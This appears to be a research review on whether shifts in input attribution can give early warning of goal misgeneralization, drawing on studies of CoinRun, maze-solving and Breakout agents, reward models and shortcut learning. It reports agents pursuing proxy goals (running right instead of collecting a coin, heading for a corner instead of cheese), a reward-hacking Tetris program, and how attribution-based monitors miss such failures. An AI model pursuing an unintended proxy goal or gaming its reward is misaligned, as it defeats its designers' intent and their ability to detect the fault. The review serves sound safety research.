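# Can Shifts in Input Attribution Give Early Warning of Goal Misgeneralization?

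## Goal misgeneralization, input attribution and what counts as an early warning

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward they gave it in training was correct. It is hard to catch during training because a model with an unintended goal can score as well as one with the intended goal, as long as both goals require the same actions. The difference shows only in situations where the two goals require different actions.

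Input attribution comes from research on explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a single output and scores each part of the input (each pixel, word or table column) by how much it contributed. If a model comes to depend on the wrong part of its input, the scores might change while its outputs are still right, and someone watching the scores could step in early. Few researchers have tested this idea on goal misgeneralization. Much of the nearest evidence concerns classifiers that depend on the wrong feature, a related but slightly different failure.

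### Capable, with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In their best-known case, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the end anyway. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if, in an out-of-distribution environment (one unlike those it trained on), it earns little of the training reward, R, because it acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. R is the intended goal, and R′ is a proxy goal that earned the same reward in training but differs from R elsewhere.

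The formal definition makes "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. The path could come from an agent pursuing some reward function, or from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without a goal. The path's probability is calculated under each explanation, averaged over many candidate rewards or many candidate rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the agent explanation fits better. Langosco and colleagues checked this on paths they generated in a small gridworld. For paths that headed reliably for the goal's old position, the probability that they came from an agent was above 99.9%. For a policy that had only memorized one route and otherwise wandered, it was about 7%. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice people judge by eye whether behavior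 looks goal-directed.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to any learning system. It counts a model as capable of a task if a little tuning gets it to perform the task well, and counts the model's behavior as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. A model misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new setting, it is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, so it suits attribution, which measures how outputs depend on inputs and cannot directly identify a goal.

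The running example in their paper contrasts goal misgeneralization with a plain loss of skill. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot as competently as before, repeatedly incurred penalties, and did far worse than a random policy would have.

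The two failures need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of which outcomes earn reward. A better world model should reduce incompetence. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better world model lets the agent plan more effectively toward the wrong outcome, so an improvement that normally helps generalization can make matters worse.

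Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the model scores highly on that flawed measure. A model that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly on the training reward once it is in unfamiliar situations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the difference as one between an incorrect specification and an underspecified one, and adds that a single case can involve both. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a clear example of underspecification, in which developers train an agent to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent might learn to predict correctness, or it might learn to predict what label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they differ on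 adversarial code. Inspecting the labels would not reveal which one the agent had learned.

### When a proxy can take hold

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to build robust skills, since otherwise agents tend to memorize action sequences that fail when anything changes. There must also be a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it in the new environment. Almost any realistic task meets these conditions, but they are not sufficient. The outcome depends mostly on the inductive bias of the model and training method, meaning which of several equally good solutions the method tends to find. The researchers expect it to favor proxies that rest on simpler features or that give reward more often than the intended goal.

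Training can produce a policy that follows the proxy even if the proxy does not match the intended goal in every training situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) divides training situations into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so training does not penalize following the proxy. In a distinguishing situation, some policy that is best for the proxy scores well below the best possible on the intended goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere then scores at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the proxy policy. For example,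 if 1% of situations are distinguishing and training ends within 0.01 of the best score, the score alone cannot rule out the proxy policy. The paper's theorem shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek colored shapes in small mazes, some on one target and some on two targets in succession. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to influence choices more than color, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through a second stage that rewarded something else. These are toy agents, but if the pattern holds more widely, the dependence that later causes trouble may be in place long before anyone deploys the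 model, so a search for early signs should include training.

### Shortcut learning

Most research on models that depend on the wrong thing uses the term "shortcut learning" instead of "goal misgeneralization". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judge by shape, count white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. All three give the right answer on new images from the same source, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network learned. A standard fully connected network learned location, and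 its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location.

The structure is the same as in goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues treat the image cases as instances of it. One of their examples is a classifier deliberately trained on wolves photographed in snow. It learned to call any snowy picture a wolf, so it can be described as having the goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more careful. They argue that in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples, it is difficult to say whether a wrong answer reflects missing skill or a wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, they say, skill corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what earns reward. For Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the difference is that goal misgeneralization involves a shortcut reward function instead of a shortcut policy.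 Geirhos and colleagues also count reward hacking as a kind of shortcut (for instance, a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing), but goal misgeneralization excludes it.

An attribution method can score the snow in a wolf photograph because the snow is a set of pixels. But an agent's proxy may be something like "go to the corner", which no single object in the picture represents. Results from classifiers are therefore good evidence on whether attribution can detect reliance on a visible feature, but weaker evidence on whether it can expose a goal. Here, a model relies on a feature if changing or removing that feature changes the model's output.

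### Four ways to score an input

An attribution method takes a model f and an input x with parts x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns one number for each part.

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Gradient×input multiplies the gradient by the input's value, giving xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. To show why the multiplication matters, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula for the future value of two investments, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so each unit of money adds more in the second investment. But with 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient×input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first.

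Gradients can miss a contribution altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, picks a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and computes

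(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x.

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the expected output when the model has only the features in the set S. If the features are added one at a time in some order, v changes by some amount when feature i is added. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the widely used SHAP method on this definition.

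The methods can disagree even on trivial functions. For the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between those answers somewhat subjective. The disagreement is also considerable on real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method makes assumptions about the baseline or about what it means for a feature to be absent. Anyone tracking changes in attribution therefore has to keep the method and baseline fixed, or the changes may come from the measurement itself.

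### A model with two features

A very small case shows why attribution might reveal something that outputs hide. A linear model sees two features that are always equal in training, so that every training input is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The intended goal depends on the first feature, and the second is a proxy. Training could produce either of these models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
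| Weights | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Output on (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient×input on (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Output on (1, −1) | 0.8 | −0.8 |

No test of the models' outputs on the training distribution can tell them apart. But their attributions on an ordinary training input are reversed, and from this we can correctly predict that model A will follow the first feature and model B the second when the features separate. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores. So does the usual form of SHAP, which for a linear model multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's distance from its training average, which is zero here.

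Observational Shapley values, a popular variant, would not reveal the problem at all. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of defining the expected output when a feature is missing. The interventional way fills in the missing feature independently of the others, while the observational way infers it from the features that are present. Since the two features here always match, knowing either one is as good as knowing both, so observational Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for both model A and model B. Chen and colleagues defend this behavior when the purpose is to learn about the data, but it is the wrong choice for finding out what the model relies on.

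Attribution works in this example because it measures the effect of a change slightly outside the training distribution. The gradient with respect to the first feature describes how the output would change if that feature moved and the second did not, which never happened in training. Running the model on (1, −1) would be just as informative. Attribution is more practical for real inputs, which have thousands of parts, because nobody can try every combination, while gradient methods score all the parts in one pass or a few hundred. But a deep network, unlike a linear model, can respond differently to the same change at different inputs, so its sensitivity near a training input may be a poor guide to its behavior far from that input. Researchers disagree about how faithful attribution is in real networks, meaning how well it matches what the networks rely on.

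### Three kinds of attribution shift

The example so far compares two finished models, so it doesn't show attribution shifting over time. A change in attribution can mean three different things, each with different implications for early warning.

Attribution can change between inputs while the model stays the same. Monitoring methods for deployed models, such as the one in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), use such changes. In the two-feature case, moving from (1, 1) to (1, −1) changes model B's scores from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.1, −0.9) and the healthy model A's scores from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.1). The second score changes sign in both, so a monitor that looked only for a change of sign would flag both models. The change also arrives with the input that causes the failure, which leaves no time to act unless milder inputs came first.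 A more basic problem is that a frozen model that misgeneralizes its goal relied on the proxy all along. Its pattern of reliance may be exactly the same before and during the failure, in which case a monitor would have to look for a wrong pattern that does not change.

Attribution can also change between checkpoints, the saved versions of one model at successive points in training. Suppose further training gradually moves the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) while keeping their sum at 1. Outputs on the training inputs never change. At (0.6, 0.4), the output on (1, −1) is 0.2, which still has the correct sign. The sign becomes wrong only after the weights pass (0.5, 0.5), and by then the attributions have been changing for some time. This is the most favorable setting for an early warning, provided someone recomputes the scores on a fixed set of inputs, called a probe set, so that any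 change must come from the model.

The last possibility is a difference between two models, such as A and B, or an original and a fine-tuned version when nobody saved the intermediate checkpoints. Such a comparison doesn't track change over time, but it can still serve as a warning if someone makes it before deployment. It also needs a reference model that people have reason to trust.

### What a warning has to do

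Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed models to detect goal misgeneralization, "ideally before it becomes catastrophic." In a stricter sense, an early warning should appear before the first wrong output, and the gap between the two is the lead time. A score that first changes on the input that produces the error has a lead time of zero, though it may help explain the failure afterwards.

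The signal also has to separate harmful change from harmless change, which makes the two-feature example less encouraging than it first looks. Suppose the features are the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, suitably rescaled. A model could switch from one to the other, completely reversing its attributions, without ever causing harm, because the two readings always agree. The attribution scores would be identical to those in the dangerous case. The cases differ in whether the two features will keep agreeing where the model is used, which attribution scores don't measure.

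False alarms matter because real failures are presumably rare. Suppose one checkpoint in a thousand has gone wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of a thousand checkpoints, it would raise about fifty false alarms and roughly one true one. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, so people would soon stop reading them.

A useful warning should not depend on knowing the proxy beforehand, since designers who could name the proxy would add training situations that penalize it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training method does not assume this knowledge either. A flight-booking example from Shah and colleagues suggests that attribution might sometimes provide such a warning. An assistant infers a traveler's preferences about cost, stops and night flights from past bookings, in which she always chose the non-stop flight. Her true weights on these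 features are (−1, −5, −3). The assistant infers (1, −5, 2), which fits every booking equally well, and then picks an expensive night flight, the worst option available. Anyone who looked at the gradient for cost would have seen that the assistant favored higher prices, even if they had not suspected it. They would only have needed to know what the intended goal should depend on, which is much harder to specify for a screen full of pixels than for three labeled features.

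Finally, attribution has to add something to what simpler checks show. Ordinary held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem, since the proxy passes that test by construction. A test on out-of-distribution inputs is more informative, and Geirhos and colleagues want such tests to become standard practice. They ask that each test involve a clear change from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be hard for most current models. Ablation, which removes or neutralizes a feature to see whether the output changes, is another simple check. Out-of-distribution tests and ablation both work best when someone already has a guess about which features might separate, so attribution would be most valuable when nobody has one. If designers do have a guess, running the model on the equivalent of (1, −1) tests it more directly than an attribution score can.

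## The CoinRun agent: attribution marked the coin, but the agent ignored it

Two studies of CoinRun, a simple computer game, together come close to a direct test of attribution. One team used attribution to study an agent that played the game well, and a year later other researchers found that the same agent was pursuing the wrong goal. The first team's results therefore show how a proxy goal can look in attribution to people who don't expect one.

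*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never played. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. Collecting the coin gives a fixed reward, which is the only reward in the game. A level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a seed number. The supply of new levels is practically endless, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them, but the program always puts the coin at the end of the level.

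### A network that seemed easy to understand

In 2020 a team led by Jacob Hilton trained a network on CoinRun for about two billion time steps and published it. The network takes in one small image of the game, has no memory, and outputs a policy and a value estimate. The policy gives a probability for each of nine actions, and the next action is sampled from those probabilities. The value estimate predicts future reward, with a small discount for delay. Since only the coin gives reward, the estimate is roughly the chance of finishing the level. During training, actions that turn out better than the value estimate predicted become more likely. After training, the value estimate plays no part in choosing actions.

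The trained network failed about one level in 200. To find out how it worked, the team applied integrated gradients to the value estimate. They scored the activity of a layer partway through the network instead of the pixels, because that layer seemed to respond to whole objects. The baseline was zero activity. These scores apply to internal features rather than the input, but the layer preserves position, so the team could overlay them on the game image.

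The layer has 32 channels at every position, which makes too many scores to read. The researchers therefore collected scores from a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern was a combination of channels, usually dominated by one. They named each pattern by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most strongly. One pattern picked out coins, another buzzsaws, and another enemies moving left.

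The scores mostly had the expected signs, with coins raising the value estimate and enemies lowering it. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall activated the coin feature, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step. It was natural to conclude that the network recognized coins and associated them with a higher value.

Other checks were just as reassuring. The team trained more networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers rated their features, partly by whether the attributions made sense. They judged between 70% and 96% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100,000 levels, and those networks completed more than 99% of unseen levels. The team acknowledged that the ratings were subjective. Still, a network can evidently have sensible-looking features and generalize well to new levels of the same kind without its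 designers knowing what it would do if the coin were somewhere else.

Oddly, when the character was running right at full speed, the coin feature also responded strongly to a small square in the corner of the screen that encoded the character's horizontal speed. Some scores also had the wrong sign, or both signs in neighboring positions. The team's best guess was that the network could divide credit arbitrarily between things that always occur together, such as coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. This is the two-feature model of the previous section in a real game, and the coin and the wall are the two features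 that would later matter.

### What the team confirmed by editing the network

Hilton's team also edited the network to remove a feature and counted how often the edited agent failed. The edit subtracts the part of the layer's activity that lies along the feature's direction and passes the rest to the next layer. The team tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed because of each kind of obstacle.

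| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws and left its other skills almost untouched, which is good evidence that the feature was real. Because the edit changed the agent's behavior, the feature must have affected the policy as well as the value estimate. But the edit caused only about 40% as much damage as making the buzzsaws truly invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the analysis missed.

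Both of these edits concerned hazards. The team did not report the same test for the coin feature, whose role later came into question. Removing that feature and running the agent on ordinary levels would have tested its role without moving any coins. If the agent had still finished nearly every level, that would have suggested the coin had little to do with its choice of actions. The buzzsaw result is a reason for caution, since the network might have kept some other way of detecting coins.

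### The same network with the coin moved

In 2021, while Langosco and colleagues were still working on their study, members of the group tested Hilton's published network on levels where the coin had been moved. Just like their own agents, the network collected the coin if it happened to run into it and otherwise continued to the end of the level.

Agents often bump into the coin by accident, which makes the failure harder to measure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often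 than a policy that couldn't see the coin would. The coin may therefore have had a weak effect on the agent, so "ignored" is a fair summary of the behavior but perhaps not an exact one.

The group then applied the Hilton team's attribution tools to the levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they looked for new features in frames from these levels, they found none that responded only to coins, though several responded to coins along with other things, such as buzzsaws or colored ground. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. They also tracked the value estimate through one complete run. It may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the wall at the right end came into view.

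The coin's attribution score was positive in ordinary levels, where the agent reached the coin, and mostly vanished in levels where the agent failed. At first sight, this is the kind of shift that could give early warning of goal misgeneralization.

### Other explanations for the shift

Hilton praised the experiments and agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. But in a reply to the group, he gave several reasons the change in attribution might have other causes.

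The network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from a slightly different later version, which lacks the squares that encode speed. The test therefore changed both the coin's position and the presence of the squares. This may matter because the coin feature had responded to one of those squares as well as to coins, so removing the squares could have weakened the feature wherever the coin was. Hilton pointed out that a network trained on the later version was also available, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison.

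The group also used the new levels both to choose the features and to score them. The factorization keeps only the patterns that account for a lot of attribution, so it could have left out a coin feature whose score was small but still positive. Keeping the features found in ordinary levels and recomputing only their scores would rule this out. Feature names can also be misleading, because the patches that activate a feature most strongly may all contain coins even if the feature gives coins little weight.

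Hilton also pointed out that a lower score is ambiguous, because each score is the product of how active the feature is and how sensitive the value estimate is to it. Suppose the coin feature in an ordinary level has an activation of 4 and an average sensitivity of 0.01, for a score of 0.04. The score falls to 0.01 if either the activation drops to 1 or the sensitivity drops to 0.0025. In the first case, the network has trouble recognizing a coin that isn't next to a wall, which is closer to a lack of skill. In the second, it recognizes the coin as well as before but gives it less weight, which is closer to having a different goal. The published scores can't distinguish these cases, and Hilton expected a mixture of the two.

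### The policy and the value estimate followed different proxies

For their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues ran more controlled tests on their own agents. They first compared value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is an ablation, so it measures reliance on the coin without the assumptions that attribution needs.

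They also made attribution maps by taking the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. They used only the size of the scores because the signs were hard to interpret (a buzzsaw sometimes got a positive score). The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, in both ordinary levels and levels with moved coins. These maps were less conclusive than the ablation. The researchers wrote that the maps alone showed only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

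To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall, as the evidence so far suggests, the researchers built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. An agent with that goal should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through it. All 114 times this agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. In a typical run, it kept going even though its value estimate had peaked just before the wall.

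The policy had apparently learned "move right", while the value estimate had learned "be at the wall", and the designers intended neither. The two could differ because the value estimate only guides training. Ordinary levels end as soon as the agent reaches the coin beside the wall, so the agent had never needed to go past the wall, and nothing had forced the two outputs to be consistent there.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect such differences. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, the collection of games that includes the later version of CoinRun. Some agents used one network for both the policy and the value estimate, and others used two. Compared with the features of a shared network, those of a separate policy network carried 23% more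 information about which action the agent had just taken, and those of a separate value network carried 48% less. Garcin and colleagues argue that the two tasks need different information, so a shared network is rarely ideal for both. In the CoinRun agents, the policy and value estimate shared most of one network, but each can still weigh the shared features differently.

The coin's positive score in the 2020 result therefore meant that the coin raised the network's prediction of success, not that the agent would go and get it, which is the most natural reading. To learn about an agent's goal, researchers should presumably attribute its actions instead.

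Even that might not have revealed this proxy, because "move right" need not depend on anything in the picture. Suppose a policy favors right over left by 3 units on a blank screen and by 3.1 units on a typical frame. Integrated gradients with the blank screen as baseline would divide only the difference of 0.1 among the pixels. The map would miss the preference that explains nearly all of the agent's behavior, because that preference is already present at the baseline. Researchers might notice that the coin received very little attribution, but only if they thought to check.

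### Why attribution gave no advance warning

Both groups studied Hilton's network after its weights were fixed, so the coin's attribution score changed only on the inputs that produced the wrong behavior. A monitor checking each frame might have given a moment's warning, after the coin appeared on screen and before the agent ran past it. But the coin was visibly out of place by then, and a detector for unfamiliar images could have reacted just as fast without attribution.

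That left only a fixed pattern in ordinary levels as a possible early warning, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the published network, the coin's positive score misleadingly suggested that the agent had learned the intended goal. In the agents from the 2022 paper, the prominence of the end wall was a clue present in ordinary levels from the start. But few people would have taken it for a warning, because the wall predicts reward very well in those levels, and an agent that was pursuing the coin might use it too.

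Attribution would have had more chance of giving a warning during training, but neither group reported tracking it across checkpoints. Work on another game suggests that doing so could be worthwhile. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used a fixed probe set to track attribution in agents learning to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Early in training, attribution moved toward the ball and the paddle before scores noticeably improved. Later, agents trained by two of the methods gave about 60% of their attribution to the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two, although one agent of each type could reach a similar score. When the researchers changed the color of the bricks, the first group failed almost completely, while the second was barely affected.

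The brick scores thus identified a weakness that the game score did not show, but it was different from the CoinRun agent's. The Breakout agents lost their ability to play, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its ability and used it to go to the wrong place. Beylier and colleagues also had to decide beforehand which objects to measure. In CoinRun, a list of the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws would have left out the wall.

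### Moving the coin is simpler, if someone thinks of it

Watching the agent in a level with a moved coin is a better test of a suspected proxy than reading an attribution map. Training on such levels can also fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent's failures fell sharply, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over only the last fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The share of levels needed varies by game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games with similar proxies, and in two of them ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one, while in the third 1% was enough.

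Attribution might still help designers who do not suspect a proxy, by showing them which features to separate. The best evidence comes from reward models, networks that learn to predict reward so that agents can train on their predictions. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained one on a small grid in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a goal block. The model received two successive frames. The correct rule needs both, because the agent covers the block when it arrives and only the earlier frame shows where the block was. To the researchers' surprise, the gradients were concentrated almost entirely in the later frame. They guessed that the model predicted a reward whenever that frame showed no goal block, and tested this with made-up frames. When they deleted the goal block, the model predicted a reward of about 1, although the correct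 answer was 0. When they added a second block, it predicted about 0 even though the agent had reached a goal. In the submarine game Seaquest, a similar method showed that another reward model was using the score display.

Attribution revealed a shortcut nobody had suspected, and a direct test confirmed it. But Michaud and colleagues also found that the shortcut often did little harm. In a version of the grid with two goal blocks, the reward model's predictions were badly wrong, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Correctly identifying what the model relied on was therefore not enough to predict whether an agent would misbehave.

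Attribution maps for game-playing agents are also easy to over-interpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 46 claims that researchers had based on such maps and found that only three had further experimental support. In one of their own tests, the maps suggested that an agent playing the maze game Amidar was using the displayed score to navigate. Altering the score in several ways hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the attribution to the score stayed much the same. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

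A sensible-looking attribution map can also discourage people from asking the right question. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that played Pong well and had attribution maps that seemed reasonable. In Pong the computer's paddle constantly follows the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching its opponent's. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent failed even to catch the ball. They discovered the problem with the help of a different type of agent, which bases its decisions on a readable list of objects and the relations between them. An attribution map can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent is using it as a substitute for the ball.

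CoinRun offers suggestive but incomplete evidence that attribution can be a source of hypotheses. Odd signs in the attributions led Hilton's team to notice that coins and long walls always appear together. That observation could have led someone worried about proxy goals to move the coin. The team did not take that step, and the 2022 paper presents the moved coin as a planned demonstration of goal misgeneralization, not as an idea that came from an attribution map.

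Designers can also look for an unknown proxy without attribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that search for levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and then train on those. An agent that follows a proxy does badly wherever the proxy fails, so the search tends to find those levels. In one game, ordinary training worked only when about 10% of levels separated the proxy from the intended goal, while these methods worked with 1%. One method succeeded even when it started with no such levels, provided the search could edit levels in ways that separated the two. It needed a simulator that could produce those levels and a reward that was still correct in them, and in one of the games poor estimates of the best possible score misdirected the search. Attribution needs neither a simulator nor a reward, so it is most useful where designers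 can't build the levels that would expose the proxy, but there they would also have no easy way to check its results.

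## Maze and gridworld agents: evidence from inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, and other researchers later studied one of these networks in more detail than the CoinRun agent has been. They changed the network's internal signals and watched where the agent went. These experiments directly test what the network relies on, so they show what an attribution method would have to detect to give a warning.

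Each maze has a new random layout with no loops, so only one shortest route connects any two squares. The agent starts at the bottom left, sees the whole maze as a small color image, and earns a reward only for reaching the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, with the cheese always in the top-right corner for the first, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 area for the second, and so on up to 15×15. A larger area made the agents better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea for this kind of task to a 2019 proposal for producing goal misgeneralization, so researchers who studied these agents knew which proxy to expect.

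### Sometimes the cheese, sometimes the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network trained with the cheese in a 5×5 area. They tested it on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, focusing on those where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 such mazes, and in the rest it often went toward the corner. In an earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the same team cautioned that the agent's goals are richer than these two, because in some mazes it heads for neither.

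The agent was more likely to get the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the fork, and close to the fork in a straight line. A simple statistical model using these three distances correctly predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of mazes. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only the number of steps determines how soon the agent can collect its reward. The agent also did not always take nearby cheese. In one maze, it came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner.

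### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly preserves the maze's layout. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of them had high values wherever the cheese was. To check whether the agent's choices depend on these channels, they replaced the values in all 11 with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

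The channels evidently carry the cheese's location, but they must also carry other information, or the second figure would have been close to zero. Another measurement averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. The change was 1.26% when the values came from mazes with the cheese in a random place, and 0.88% when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, both figures were between 0.5% and 0.6%. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

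The team could also steer the agent. When they set a single number in channel 55 to a large positive value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze. They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route from the start to the target. On 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At these averages, editing all 11 channels about doubles the chance that the agent follows a ten-move direct route exactly, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

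Putting real cheese at the target worked even better. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find, much as Hilton's team concluded about buzzsaws in CoinRun. Attribution scores for the 11 known channels would therefore understate how much the agent relies on the cheese. The edits also became less effective as the target moved away from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests the corner still influenced the agent.

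It is less clear whether such edits change what the agent pursues or only what it perceives. In another experiment, the team recorded the layer's activity with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference as the agent moved through the maze. The agent mostly stopped seeking the cheese, and often acted just as it did when there was no cheese. Adding the difference instead had no effect, perhaps because the agent could already see the cheese. If subtracting the difference hides the cheese, the edit removes the agent's ability to detect it without changing the agent's goal.

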